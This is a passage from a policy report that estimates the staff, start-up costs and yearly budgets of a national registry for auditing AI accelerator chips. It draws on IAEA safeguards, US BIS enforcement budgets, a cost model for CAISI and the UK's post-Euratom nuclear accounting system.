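To estimate lost output, Baker assumed that inspections cost each nuclear facility two days of production a year. Nuclear energy sales make up 0.4% of gross world product, so the loss is 0.4% × 2/365, or about 0.002% of gross world product. For chips, he assumed that each examination takes 100 chips out of use for a day and, to be cautious, that AI chips produce the entire output of the world. Detecting a violation involving 10,000 chips requires examining about 0.023% of all chips, however many exist. The loss is 0.023% × 100/365, or 0.006%, three times the nuclear figure.

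Baker calls these estimates back-of-the-envelope and says readers should not treat them as a robust prediction. He also warns that costs could be much higher if inspectors had to interrupt chip factories to check their output.

### The same calculation with fewer chips and a lower threshold

At about $31,000 each, the price used earlier for an H100, 2.5 billion accelerators would cost $78 trillion, so today's stock must be far smaller. The first row of the table assumes 20 million accelerators, worth about $620 billion, and the second allows for five times as many. All the figures are for one round a year and a 90% detection probability.

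| Accelerators in the world | To detect 100,000 missing | To detect 10,000 missing | To detect 1,000 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 460 | 4,600 | 46,000 |
| 100 million | 2,300 | 23,000 | 230,000 |
| 2.5 billion | 58,000 | 580,000 | 5.8 million |

With 20 million accelerators and Baker's thresholds, inspectors would examine far fewer items than the IAEA does. Even at the reference state's threshold of 1,000, with two rounds a year, they would examine about 92,000 chips, two-thirds of the IAEA's 140,000 items. The stock would have to reach about 300 million accelerators for them to examine ten times as many items as the IAEA.

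The number of visits would reach that limit sooner. In the reference state, auditors make 60 visits a year to 25 sites, which hold 8,000 accelerators on average. At the same ratios worldwide, the present 20 million accelerators would fill 2,500 sites and need 6,000 visits a year, about twice the IAEA's total. With 97 million accelerators, visits would reach ten times the IAEA's total. However, if the average site held 30,000 accelerators, inspectors could cover the present 20 million with 1,600 visits a year. Baker's conclusion therefore depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips.

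Lost output would be about 30 times the nuclear figure if inspectors had to detect 1,000 missing chips and each examination were as disruptive as Baker assumed. They would have to examine 0.23% of the stock in each round, and one round a year would cost 0.063% of world output. But Baker's inspectors look for tampering, whereas a registry's auditors mostly need to confirm that a chip is present. If a check stopped one eight-chip server for an hour, it would use up 8 accelerator-hours instead of Baker's 2,400. Two rounds a year would then cost about a fifth of the nuclear figure, even if AI chips produced all of the world's output.

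The same assumption determines how much operators in the reference state would lose. At $2 per accelerator-hour, stopping one server for an hour in each of the 920 yearly checks would cost them about $15,000 in total. If each check took up 2,400 accelerator-hours, the total would be $4.4 million. The cost could be higher if auditors unplugged servers during a training run, because thousands of accelerators may have to wait for the missing server. Halting 10,000 accelerators for half an hour, for example, uses up 5,000 accelerator-hours.

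By comparison, 17 registry staff at $100,000 each would cost $1.7 million a year. Badly planned checks could therefore cost operators more than the registry costs the state. Auditors can avoid most of this cost by leaving servers running where possible and saving disruptive tests for servers already out of service for repairs. Germany's government similarly expected reporting to its energy register to cost data centers far more than the staff would cost the states.

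### What BIS asked for in 2027

BIS has the largest published budget that covers the oversight of AI chips. In his July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked for the enforcement unit's funding to rise from $122 million in fiscal year 2026 to $301 million in 2027. The unit would grow from 299 positions to 669, and the number of enforcement officials posted abroad from 25 to 65. A separate $11.7 million would pay for 38 engineers and other technical experts, whose assessments help BIS decide whether an export needed a licence.

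Dividing the increases by the added positions gives two unit costs:

$179 million / 370 enforcement positions = about $484,000 each

$11.7 million / 38 engineers = about $308,000 each

Most of the enforcement money would go to criminal investigators. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports a request for nearly $152 million to hire 290 agents and 23 support specialists, or about $485,000 per position. The other 57 positions are for analysts, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. If the rest of the increase is for them, each analyst position would cost about $475,000. These figures are the requested funding divided by the number of positions, not salaries.

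An analyst costs nearly as much as an investigator, which is odd because an investigator needs a vehicle and may live abroad. BIS also requests $19.8 million for 40 analysts to work on Section 232, the law behind the national-security tariffs. That is $495,000 per analyst, $187,000 more than for an engineer. Salaries are unlikely to explain such a gap, so some of the money probably pays for software, contractors, offices or raises for existing staff. None of these accounts breaks the sums down in enough detail to confirm this.

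The previous year's request, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), includes proposed legal wording that would let the agency spend its money on law-enforcement vehicles, rewards for informers, local contract workers abroad, and medical care for the families of staff posted there. A host state whose auditors work within its borders and leave arrests to the police would need little of this.

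### Positions and years of work

A position is a job that an agency may fill, while a full-time equivalent (FTE) is one year of full-time work. The two numbers can differ a lot in the first year because most new employees start after the year has begun. In its 2026 request, BIS asked for $106 million for 226 new enforcement positions but expected 176 FTE from them. That is $469,000 per position and $602,000 per FTE. For engineers, it asked for $6 million for 19 positions and 16 FTE, or $316,000 per position and $375,000 per FTE.

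If BIS filled the 370 new enforcement positions in the 2027 request at the same pace, they would provide about 288 FTE in the first year, at roughly $620,000 each. That figure probably overstates the long-term cost, because it includes training and equipment that BIS doesn't have to buy every year. But a registry that based its second-year budget on first-year salaries would run short of money once all its staff worked a full year.

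Dividing a budget increase by the number of added positions can also overstate the cost of each one if existing staff have become more expensive. GAO found that BIS funding grew by $97 million between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 while the number of positions rose by 182, which works out to $533,000 per added position. But BIS had $191 million for 585 positions in 2024, an average of $326,000. The higher figure includes 11 years of pay rises and other cost increases for the whole bureau. The 2027 figures could contain the same error on a smaller scale.

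For a registry, the average cost per position is therefore a better guide than the increase. An enforcement position at BIS cost an average of $348,000 in 2024 and, according to Kessler's figures, $408,000 in 2026.

### Different totals for the same request

Published accounts of the 2027 request disagree about how much of it is for enforcement. Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, puts it at about $255 million out of $450 million, while Kessler puts it at $301 million. Torres's figure may include only the enforcement spending that BIS classifies as defense-related. In the 2026 request, that was $158.1 million of the $192.0 million for enforcement. The same proportion of $301 million would be about $248 million, which is close to Torres's figure. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

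Sources also differ on the number of new staff. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement* (2026) says BIS wants to add 1,077 positions. That number is almost certainly the bureau's total, which is how Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) quote it. The added positions come to 448: 370 in enforcement, 38 engineers and 40 tariff analysts. Dividing the $215 million increase by 1,077 gives a cost of about $200,000 per new employee, less than half the figure for 448 positions.

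Some summaries list the 40 new posts abroad separately from the 290 agents. But the agents, support specialists and enforcement analysts already add up to 370, so the posts abroad are presumably included in that total.

### What Congress has approved

An agency's budget request is a poor guide to what it will receive. For fiscal year 2026, BIS requested $303 million and Congress approved $235 million. Enforcement was to have $192 million and 473 positions that year, compared with the $122 million and 299 positions in Kessler's testimony.

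For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give BIS $414.2 million, 92% of the request and 76% more than in 2026. But the bill was not yet law in mid-November. A text dated 12 November from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) is marked as a draft for the committee's own use, ahead of a session to amend it. The fiscal year had begun on 1 October, so BIS was six weeks into it without the full-year budget it needed to plan its hiring.

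A registry could face the same delay. If it has to train auditors for seven months before they can lead a visit, and its budget arrives three months late, new recruits will contribute almost nothing in their first financial year. A host state could avoid this by approving the first two or three years of funding together.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that even $450 million would not give BIS all the resources its duties require, so they favour methods that private companies can carry out. Congress may also add to those duties. Roll Call reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export-control bills, some of them on advanced chips, the day before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the request in April.

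### How BIS arrived at its numbers

Kessler told the committee that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". One order of magnitude would be 2,990 positions, so taken literally, the phrase means tens of thousands of people. But the more detailed reasoning in the 2026 request is about cases per agent, not how many missing chips BIS should be able to detect.

In that request, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the average workload as 23 cases per agent in one place and 26 in another. Agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations have 6 to 10. BIS had about 150 criminal investigators and wanted 193 more. At 23 cases each, the existing agents had about 3,450 in total. Dividing those cases among 343 agents would give each about ten, the top of the target range.

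This holds only if the number of cases stays the same. New agents are supposed to find violations that BIS now misses, so the workload per agent may not fall as far as BIS expects, even if enforcement improves. A registry can plan its staffing more reliably because it knows how many sites to visit and how many chips to check.

BIS also used a ratio to justify the engineers. It had 33 technical staff for about 150 investigators, or one for every 4.5, and said it needed at least 19 more to keep a similar ratio. But 52 technical staff for 343 investigators would be one for every 6.6. Keeping the original ratio would take about 42 more engineers. The reference state's plan is close to BIS's current ratio, with one firmware specialist for five other auditors, three of whom are former data-center technicians.

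### What a check abroad costs

BIS officers abroad do the work most similar to that of a registry's auditors. The bureau made 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, and officers stationed at US embassies and consulates made about 88% of those checks, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before the goods were shipped.

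BIS had 12 officers abroad in mid-2025. If that number was typical of the year, each made about 135 checks. At $484,000 per position, staff costs would be roughly $3,600 per check, close to the $3,000 per inspection that Aarne and Grunewald estimated for private auditors. The true figure could be higher, since posts abroad probably cost more than the average position, or lower, since the officers also spend time working with foreign governments.

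An auditor in the reference state takes part in about 20 visits a year. The difference from BIS's rate suggests that most BIS checks are much less thorough than a four-day visit by two auditors. Many may concern a single machine or a small shipment, and an officer can confirm in an hour or two that a laboratory still has a particular microscope. A finance ministry that used BIS's rate to plan a registry would conclude that one half-time officer could visit all 25 sites, but that officer would not have time to check the chips.

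### Whether fines could pay for the staff

Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents "bring between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually", according to Mondaq, but income from fines varies too much to support a permanent staff. BIS's 2026 request puts average fines since 2012 at more than $3.3 million per agent per year. In its most recent full year, however, the bureau imposed a little over $6.5 million in civil penalties and nearly $5 million in criminal fines. That is about $77,000 for each of 150 investigators, well below the cost of employing them.

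Kessler reports that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Much of the increase in civil penalties came from one case. In July 2025, BIS fined the design-software company Cadence $95 million, which was 88% of all the civil penalties it imposed that fiscal year.

A host state with 25 sites might go five years without a large case, so fines would be an unreliable way to fund its registry. Relying on them would also give the registry a financial reason to find violations, which operators would point out on appeal. Fines should go to the general budget, and licence fees or taxes should pay for the staff.

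### The cost model for CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests AI models and writes standards for them. It doesn't inspect chips, but it competes with AI companies for technical staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has published a cost model for CAISI that shows how to calculate a budget from a salary.

IFP's model starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the highest ordinary federal grade in Washington. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and the agency's internal costs, which gives about $351,000 per technical employee. The multiplier is based on NIST's accounts, where the ratio is 1.78. IFP adds 10% for other overheads, then another 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. The final cost is about $440,000 to $460,000 per employee, depending on whether the first 10% applies to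 the salary or to the $351,000. That is close to BIS's $484,000 for an enforcement position, although CAISI's staff need computers and outside experts instead of vehicles and posts abroad.

IFP estimates that a limited version of the center, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year. An equipped version, able to do all its tasks under the government's AI Action Plan, would cost $84 million a year. Of that larger sum, $52 million is for the technical and policy teams. The other $32 million, or 38%, pays for leadership, support staff, contracts, computing and overheads. A registry would need much less computing, but a ministry that budgeted only for inspectors would leave out similar costs.

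CAISI has never had that much money. It received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts CAISI's budget at $15 million because it counts half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, almost exactly the cost of the limited version.

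A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte would give CAISI $20 million a year, but he thinks it will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Estimates for this one small agency range from $10 million to $100 million, mainly because people disagree about what it should do. Estimates for a registry should vary much less once its detection threshold and number of visits are set.

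At the same hearing, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that CAISI's experts could easily earn more in the private sector and that he wanted people to join for limited "tours of duty". Short tours may work for testing models, but a registry's auditors take too long to train for them.

### Unit costs compared

The table combines these figures with the main unit costs from earlier sections. All amounts are yearly except those for a single check, inspection or verification.

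| Unit | Cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Added BIS enforcement position, 2027 request | $484,000 | The increase divided by new posts, mostly criminal investigators, some of them abroad |
| Added BIS enforcement FTE, 2026 request | $602,000 | First-year cost per year of work, when many recruits start late |
| Added BIS engineer, 2027 request | $308,000 | Technical staff who support investigations |
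| Average BIS position, 2024 | $326,000 | The whole bureau's funding divided by its positions |
| Technical employee at CAISI | $351,000 | IFP's estimate of salary, benefits and internal costs, before contracts and computing |
| IAEA safeguards employee, 2023 | €191,000 | The department's regular budget, including laboratories and equipment |
| Post for Germany's energy register | €69,000 | Average staff cost for officials who receive declarations |
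| BIS check abroad | $3,600 | An officer's cost, if officers did nothing but checks |
| Private inspection of chips | $3,000 | Aarne and Grunewald's estimate, with no government staff |
| IAEA verification, 2023 | €54,000 | The department's regular budget divided by its verifications |
| Landmark server for location checks | $2,000–25,000 | Running costs only, with no staff to investigate failures |

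At BIS's $484,000 per position, the reference state's 17 staff would cost $8.2 million a year, almost five times the $1.7 million they would cost at $100,000 each. Most of the difference comes from American salaries and from police work that the registry would leave to others. A host state can apply IFP's multiplier of 1.8 to its own salaries to estimate loaded costs. With that multiplier, a loaded cost of $100,000 corresponds to a salary of about $55,000. That salary may be generous for a technician in some host states, but it is too low for a firmware specialist in many others.

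## A worked staffing plan and budget for one host state

At a loaded cost of $100,000 per employee, the reference state could run a registry that detects 1,000 missing accelerators with 20 staff and about $2.6 million a year. A registry that only checked paperwork would cost about $1.4 million a year, and one meant to withstand a determined operator about $5.9 million. All three budgets are estimates based on the person-days that auditors, engineers and office staff need for their tasks, and no state has published accounts that could confirm them.

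### Assumptions behind the budgets

| Assumption | Low | Planning | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded cost per employee | $70,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Days a year for inspections and metering | 160 | 120 | 80 |
| Days a year for office tasks | 160 | 160 | 120 |
| Equipment, IT and contracts | Half the planning value | | Double the planning value |

The plan rounds fractional posts to whole people, usually up. It assumes that auditors stay five years and spend the first seven months in training. Loaded cost includes each employee's laptop and travel, so the equipment line covers only shared items, such as reference meters, with their price spread over five years. Yearly IT costs for hosting, licences and repairs are a fifth of the software's price.

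Start-up costs are harder to estimate. The closest precedent is the British system that replaced Euratom's nuclear inspectors. BEIS's *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), an impact assessment by the UK's business department, estimated that the regulator would cost about £28 million to start up and £8.6 million to £10.5 million a year to run. The start-up estimate is about three times the yearly running cost, and the high start-up values below use that ratio. The planning values are lower, partly because the British sum includes recruiting and training inspectors over nearly four years, while this budget counts trainees' pay as a yearly cost. The British figures are also forecasts, and the RPC, a committee that reviews the UK government's cost estimates, noted that they came from the regulator's own calculations.

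### A paper registry

The staff of a paper registry compare declarations with customs entries, delivery records and monthly electricity readings, and never enter a data hall. Twice a year, one hardware auditor spends a day on each site's rack map and logs. These reviews, together with answering questions about server models, take the auditor 100 days in all. One engineer spends 150 days preparing the monthly power accounts.

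The lawyers' work falls from 300 days to 190, because they have no inspectors to advise and handle perhaps two penalty cases a year instead of six. The database staff still need 404 days. Analysts need 325 days, including 45 for tracing chips that operators say they have sold or scrapped.

| Paper registry | Low | Planning | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware auditors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power engineers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
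| Lawyers | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Database and security staff | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Analysts | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Management and support | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total staff** | **9** | **11** | **15** |
| Loaded cost of staff | $630,000 | $1,100,000 | $2,250,000 |
| Equipment | $5,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| IT | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Contracted audits | $25,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| **Yearly total** | **$760,000** | **$1,360,000** | **$2,770,000** |
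| Start-up, paid once | $670,000 | $1,340,000 | $4,080,000 |

The contracted audit is a yearly security test of the database.

A paper registry costs more than half as much as one with inspectors, because it needs nearly the same law, database and analysts. It gives the state little protection against fraud, since good forgeries would go undetected. Electricity readings would probably reveal the loss of 1,000 chips from a small site, but not from a large one. A paper registry makes sense as the first year of a longer plan, but it is poor value as a permanent arrangement.

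### A sampling registry

A sampling registry adds the visits and meter checks needed to detect 1,000 missing accelerators with 90% probability. This takes 653 person-days of auditors' work a year and 490 of power engineers' work. After allowing for training, six auditors can do 636 of the 653 days, and contracted auditors can do the other 17. The budget pays for ten private inspections at $8,000 each and the $50,000 security test. The director can also compare the private inspections with the work of the registry's own staff.

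The seven office staff have time for the 45 days of tracing departed chips. The earlier total of 17 left out management, so this budget adds a director, a planner who schedules the visits and draws the pairs of auditors, and an administrator who handles purchasing and recruitment.

| Sampling registry | Low | Planning | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware auditors | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Power engineers | 3 | 4 | 7 |
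| Lawyers | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Database and security staff | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Analysts | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Management and support | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total staff** | **17** | **20** | **31** |
| Loaded cost of staff | $1,190,000 | $2,000,000 | $4,650,000 |
| Equipment | $80,000 | $160,000 | $320,000 |
| IT | $150,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Contracted audits | $65,000 | $130,000 | $260,000 |
| **Yearly total** | **$1,485,000** | **$2,590,000** | **$5,830,000** |
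| Start-up, paid once | $1,700,000 | $3,390,000 | $7,770,000 |

Evidence from factory inspections suggests that a finance ministry would be mistaken to cut the 50 days that auditors spend handing sites over to a new pair, which cost about $47,000. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers and found that teams reported fewer violations at suppliers they had visited before. Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer.

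The ministry has reason to keep a core of government auditors rather than contract out all the visits. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways of supplying auditors to a global clothing brand and found that in-house auditors did the best audits, recording more violations. The difference may be smaller for chips, because matching serial numbers takes less discretion than judging working conditions.

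### A high-assurance registry

Here the threshold is 100 missing accelerators, and the registry has to assume that an operator will forge labels, relay signals and prepare for visits. Auditors check 4,550 chips per round by attestation. They also unplug one in ten of the sampled servers from the network to make sure the attestation response comes from a chip in the rack.

| Auditors' task | Assumption | Person-days a year |
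|---|---|---|
| Scheduled visits | 25 sites, 2 visits, 2 auditors, 4 days | 400 |
| Checking the sample | 9,100 chips at 15 minutes, plus faulty servers | 816 |
| Unplugging servers | 910 servers, 15 extra minutes | 76 |
| Short-notice visits | 50 visits, 2 auditors, 3 days | 300 |
| Investigations | 24 cases at 5 days, one serious case at 120 | 240 |
| Handover between teams | 100 auditor-visits, half a day | 50 |
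| **Total** | | **1,882** |

Short-notice visits increase from ten to 50 because ten random visits would leave any given site with a 66% chance of getting none that year. With 50, the chance is 13%.

The extra investigations follow from the extra checks and analysis. CSIS pointed out in its study of American export controls that better analysts identify more suspected shell companies, which creates more work for the agents who inspect them.

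Power engineers need 820 person-days instead of 490. They check each meter twice a year, monitor readings continuously, follow up 40 anomalies and run ten stress tests. Lawyers need 430 days, mainly because they handle more penalty cases. Database and security staff need 704 because they also store and protect the meter data.

To detect 100 false entries among the 40,000 chips that leave the reference state's data centers each year, the analysts would have to trace about 909 chips to a recycler or new owner. At half a day per chip, this would take 455 days and more than double their workload.

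| High-assurance registry | Low | Planning | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware auditors | 8 | 18 | 27 |
| Power engineers | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Lawyers | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Database and security staff | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Analysts | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Management and support | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| **Total staff** | **31** | **43** | **62** |
| Loaded cost of staff | $2,170,000 | $4,300,000 | $9,300,000 |
| Equipment | $240,000 | $480,000 | $960,000 |
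| IT | $365,000 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Contracted audits | $250,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Yearly total** | **$3,025,000** | **$5,880,000** | **$12,460,000** |
| Start-up, paid once | $4,100,000 | $8,210,000 | $17,640,000 |

The low column assumes that location checks work on nearly every chip, and includes $65,000 a year for landmark servers. With those checks, the state would need 10 auditors instead of 18, even at 120 days each. How soon the software arrives may depend on American law. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. A host state shouldn't cut its auditor posts until the software is running on its own stock of chips.

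Contracted audits include 25 private inspections, two rounds of security testing, and four mock diversions in which outsiders remove servers and swap labels. These could cost much more if the registry hired firms that audit AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a very uncertain estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit of an AI company's safety and security practices. At $300,000 per site, the 25 inspections would cost $7.5 million, more than the rest of the registry's budget.

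Even the high-assurance registry might not catch every deception. Ansari describes a scale for AI audits whose highest level combines short-notice visits, attestation, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring. The scale's designers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The registry has most of these features, so its director should present the threshold of 100 as a target until mock diversions show that the staff can meet it.

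### What the start-up money buys

| Start-up item | Paper | Sampling | High-assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database and other software | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Meters, test servers and tools | $50,000 | $800,000 | $2,420,000 |
| Drafting the law and surveying power supplies | $125,000 | $290,000 | $450,000 |
| Experienced outsiders for the first year | $0 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
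| Recruitment and courses | $165,000 | $300,000 | $650,000 |
| First count of every server | $0 | $0 | $690,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,340,000** | **$3,390,000** | **$8,210,000** |

The sampling registry's equipment consists of about 130 meters at $3,000 each, one server for training and testing, two portable reference instruments, and tools for the auditors. If the law required operators to install the meters, the state would save $390,000. The high-assurance registry also needs fast meters, two more test servers, and 141 cameras.

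The high-assurance registry needs a reliable starting inventory before it can detect small losses. If two people working together spend five minutes reading the outside labels of each server, 25,000 servers would take 694 person-days. Contracted auditors could do this work for about $1,000 a day.

Software is the least certain item in the budget, and it could cost much more if the state ordered every feature at once. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, split the specification for its accounting system into functions that had to work by the end of 2018 and others that could follow during the first two years of maintenance, and encouraged bidders to quote two prices. A registry could likewise start by buying software for declarations, serial-number matching and access control, and add ownership charts and automatic meter analysis later.

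### Checking the headcounts against nuclear staffing

Applying the IAEA's ratios to 25 sites gives an estimate of 13 to 31 staff. The sampling registry's 20 staff are within that range. The paper registry has 11 because it does almost no inspecting.

The high-assurance registry has 43 posts, 12 more than the top of the range. Location checks would remove eight of those posts. Most of the remaining gap comes from tracing chips that have left a site, because there can be tens of thousands of them and nuclear material rarely leaves in that many separate pieces. The registry's auditors would also average 72 days a year in the field, compared with 51 for IAEA inspectors and 54 for auditors in the sampling registry. This might lead more of them to resign, so the assumption that they stay five years is probably optimistic.

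The sampling registry would cost about $104,000 per site, a little less than the IAEA's €119,000 per location. This fits Baker's judgement that chip inspections would cost about the same as the IAEA's or less.

The British nuclear accounting system is a harder test, because it had to do everything a national body does. BEIS expected it to need 30 to 35 staff to match Euratom's stricter standard. Utility Week had reported an earlier estimate of 20 to 25 staff to meet the UK's international obligations, so the increase may reflect a more ambitious target as well as better planning. The government had considered doing only what the IAEA required, but chose the stricter standard for the sake of its reputation, despite the extra cost.

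The British system costs nearly £300,000 per employee a year, including IT and overheads, while the sampling registry costs $130,000. British salaries explain some of the difference, and the regulator's shared services may explain more. A host state with wages similar to Britain's should budget closer to the high column.

### Which assumptions change the total most

The next table varies one assumption at a time in the sampling registry's $2.59 million planning budget. An extra day of work costs about $940 for an auditor, $830 for an engineer and $625 for office staff.

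| Assumption | From | To | Change in yearly cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 25 | 100 | +2.59 |
| | | 10 | −0.49 |
| Loaded cost per employee | $100,000 | $150,000 | +1.00 |
| | | $70,000 | −0.60 |
| Detection threshold | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | +0.95 |
| | | 5,000 chips | −0.09 |
| Remote checks | None | Video at small sites | −0.05 |
| | | Video and location checks | −0.05 to +0.14 |
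| Replacement of chips | Every 5 years | Every 3 years | +0.06 |
| | | Every 6 years | −0.02 |

Spreading the same 200,000 chips over 100 sites would double the budget, because visits, meter checks, power accounts and operators' weekly logs all increase with the number of buildings. A state could limit the extra cost by allowing large numbers of accelerators only at licensed campuses, but that would hurt small colocation companies.

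Pay could affect the budget even more in an expensive country. CSIS recommended an extra $18.4 million for 48 enforcement posts at BIS, or about $383,000 each. At that rate, the sampling registry would cost $8.3 million a year.

Lowering the threshold to 100 adds less than $1 million if nothing else changes. The high-assurance registry costs $3.3 million more than the sampling registry because it also includes short-notice visits, continuous metering, tighter security and outside tests. A state that trusted its operators but wanted more precise records could lower the threshold without paying for the other measures.

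Remote checks and chip turnover have little effect on the budget at a threshold of 1,000. At a threshold of 100, location checks would save the high-assurance registry about $500,000 to $700,000 a year, net of the cost of landmark servers. Replacing chips every three years would add about $230,000, mainly because analysts would have more departures to trace.

### Cost per accelerator and share of hardware value

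Nvidia sells many of its newest accelerators in racks of 72. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), from Data Gravity, an investor's newsletter, reviewed recent purchase orders for Nvidia's GB300 racks and put the price at just under $5.0 million per rack, or about $69,000 per accelerator, including its share of the rack. Each rack draws 132 to 140 kilowatts, or 1.8 to 1.9 kilowatts per accelerator before cooling, which is close to the reference state's figure of 2 kilowatts.

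At that price, the state's 200,000 accelerators would be worth $13.8 billion. The earlier figure of about $6 billion was for older H100 chips.

| Planning budget | Paper | Sampling | High-assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $1.36 million | $2.59 million | $5.88 million |
| Per accelerator | $6.80 | $12.95 | $29.40 |
| Per megawatt | $3,400 | $6,475 | $14,700 |
| Share of hardware value | 0.010% | 0.019% | 0.043% |

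Using other reported prices would change the shares but not their order of magnitude. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* cites a source who put the older GB200 rack at $2.8 million to $3.4 million and the GB300 at $6 million to $6.5 million. Across that range, the sampling registry would cost 0.014% to 0.033% of the hardware's value each year.

If the hardware loses its value evenly over five years, as Data Gravity assumes, hardware in the reference state loses $2.76 billion in value a year. The sampling registry would cost less than 0.1% of that each year. One rack's share of the registry's cost would be about $930 a year, compared with the $240,000 to $410,000 that Data Gravity gives for operating the rack.

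Aarne and Grunewald estimated a lower cost for private auditors, $2.50 per chip. The registry's six auditors cost $3 per accelerator, so the two estimates for inspection are close. Most of the other $10 per accelerator pays for engineers, office staff and IT.

These budgets leave out what operators spend preparing for visits and filing declarations. RPC (2017) put British nuclear operators' costs at £3.0 million a year for monitoring and reporting and £2.5 million for inspections. Together that is between half and two-thirds of the regulator's running costs. At the same proportion, operators in the reference state would spend another $1.4 million to $1.7 million a year under the sampling registry.

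### Hiring and spending over three years

The reference state could build the sampling registry in three years for about $9.7 million, including start-up costs.

| Period | New posts | Staff at the end | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, first half | Director, 2 lawyers, 2 database and security staff, 1 analyst, 1 senior hardware auditor, 1 power engineer | 8 | |
| Year 1, second half | 5 auditors, 1 administrator | 14 | $3.3 million for the year |
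| Year 2 | 3 power engineers, 1 database specialist, 1 analyst, 1 planner | 20 | $3.8 million |
| Year 3 | None | 20 | $2.6 million |

The director has to start first because someone must coordinate the law, software, recruitment and foreign negotiations. *Building A New State System Of Accountancy* shows that the British regulator worked on all of these within one project. BEIS listed managing the overall project as a separate start-up cost, one that a ministry could easily overlook.

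Auditors should follow within six months, before the database is ready, because they take longest to train. The British regulator already had 13 safeguards officers in training when the government issued its first quarterly update on leaving Euratom. The registry's recruits can practise on voluntary declarations and in a university's data hall. The registry can wait until the second year to hire most of its power engineers, since contractors can survey the sites until then.

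The database also needs a trial period. According to New Power's *ONR begins procurement to replace Euratom nuclear safeguards system*, the British system had to be ready for parallel running three months before it went live. A registry could spend a similar period comparing its records weekly with the operators' asset databases to find missing fields and badly formatted serial numbers before any penalties applied.

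At the end of the first year, the director can report how many accelerators operators have declared and how many of those entries match customs and delivery records. Nobody will have physically checked for the chips by then, so the director can't yet confirm that they are in the country.

In the second year, auditors could begin with a sample of 230 chips spread across all 25 sites. If they completed it properly, the registry could claim a 90% chance of detecting a loss of 2,000 chips, or 68% for 1,000. Any such claim should state that it covers only declared chips. It should also give the number of sampled chips that auditors could not examine, since an operator could otherwise hide a loss by citing locked rooms or broken servers.

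By the third year, the registry could claim a 90% chance of detecting 1,000 missing accelerators in each of two full rounds of 460 chips. It should do so only if operators log replacements within seven days and a mock diversion has shown that auditors recognise false chips.

The government could then decide whether to move to a high-assurance registry. That would require another 23 people, including 12 auditors who would need seven months of training before they could work alone. If the government announced the stricter threshold before they finished training, the registry would be unable to meet it.

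### Who should pay

Funding the whole registry from the national budget avoids financial dependence on operators, but makes the registry dependent on a government that may value data-center investment more than inspections. A minister who disliked an investigation could hinder it without interfering openly, by refusing to fill two auditor posts. A three-year budget, approved before the first inspection, would make this harder.

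Operators' fees relieve some of that pressure but create another. Short and colleagues found that factory auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. A fee set by law is safer than a contract between an operator and its auditor, because the operator pays the same whatever the auditors find and can't take its business elsewhere. The registry still should not let individual operators negotiate their fees.

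The UK government paid to develop the nuclear accounting system, and BEIS's *The Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations 20XX* (2020) proposed charging operators from April 2022. According to BEIS (2021), the government originally intended to keep contributing about £0.8 million a year. ONR's *Our regulatory charges* confirms that operators now pay for inspections, assessment and nuclear material accounting.

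The British proposal exempted organisations that hold small amounts of nuclear material from charges, at a cost of about £5.7 million over ten years, or 5% of the total. BEIS feared that charges would discourage them from asking the regulator for advice and make some less likely to comply. A compute registry has the same reason to exempt a university with 50 accelerators from fees, while still requiring it to declare the accelerators.

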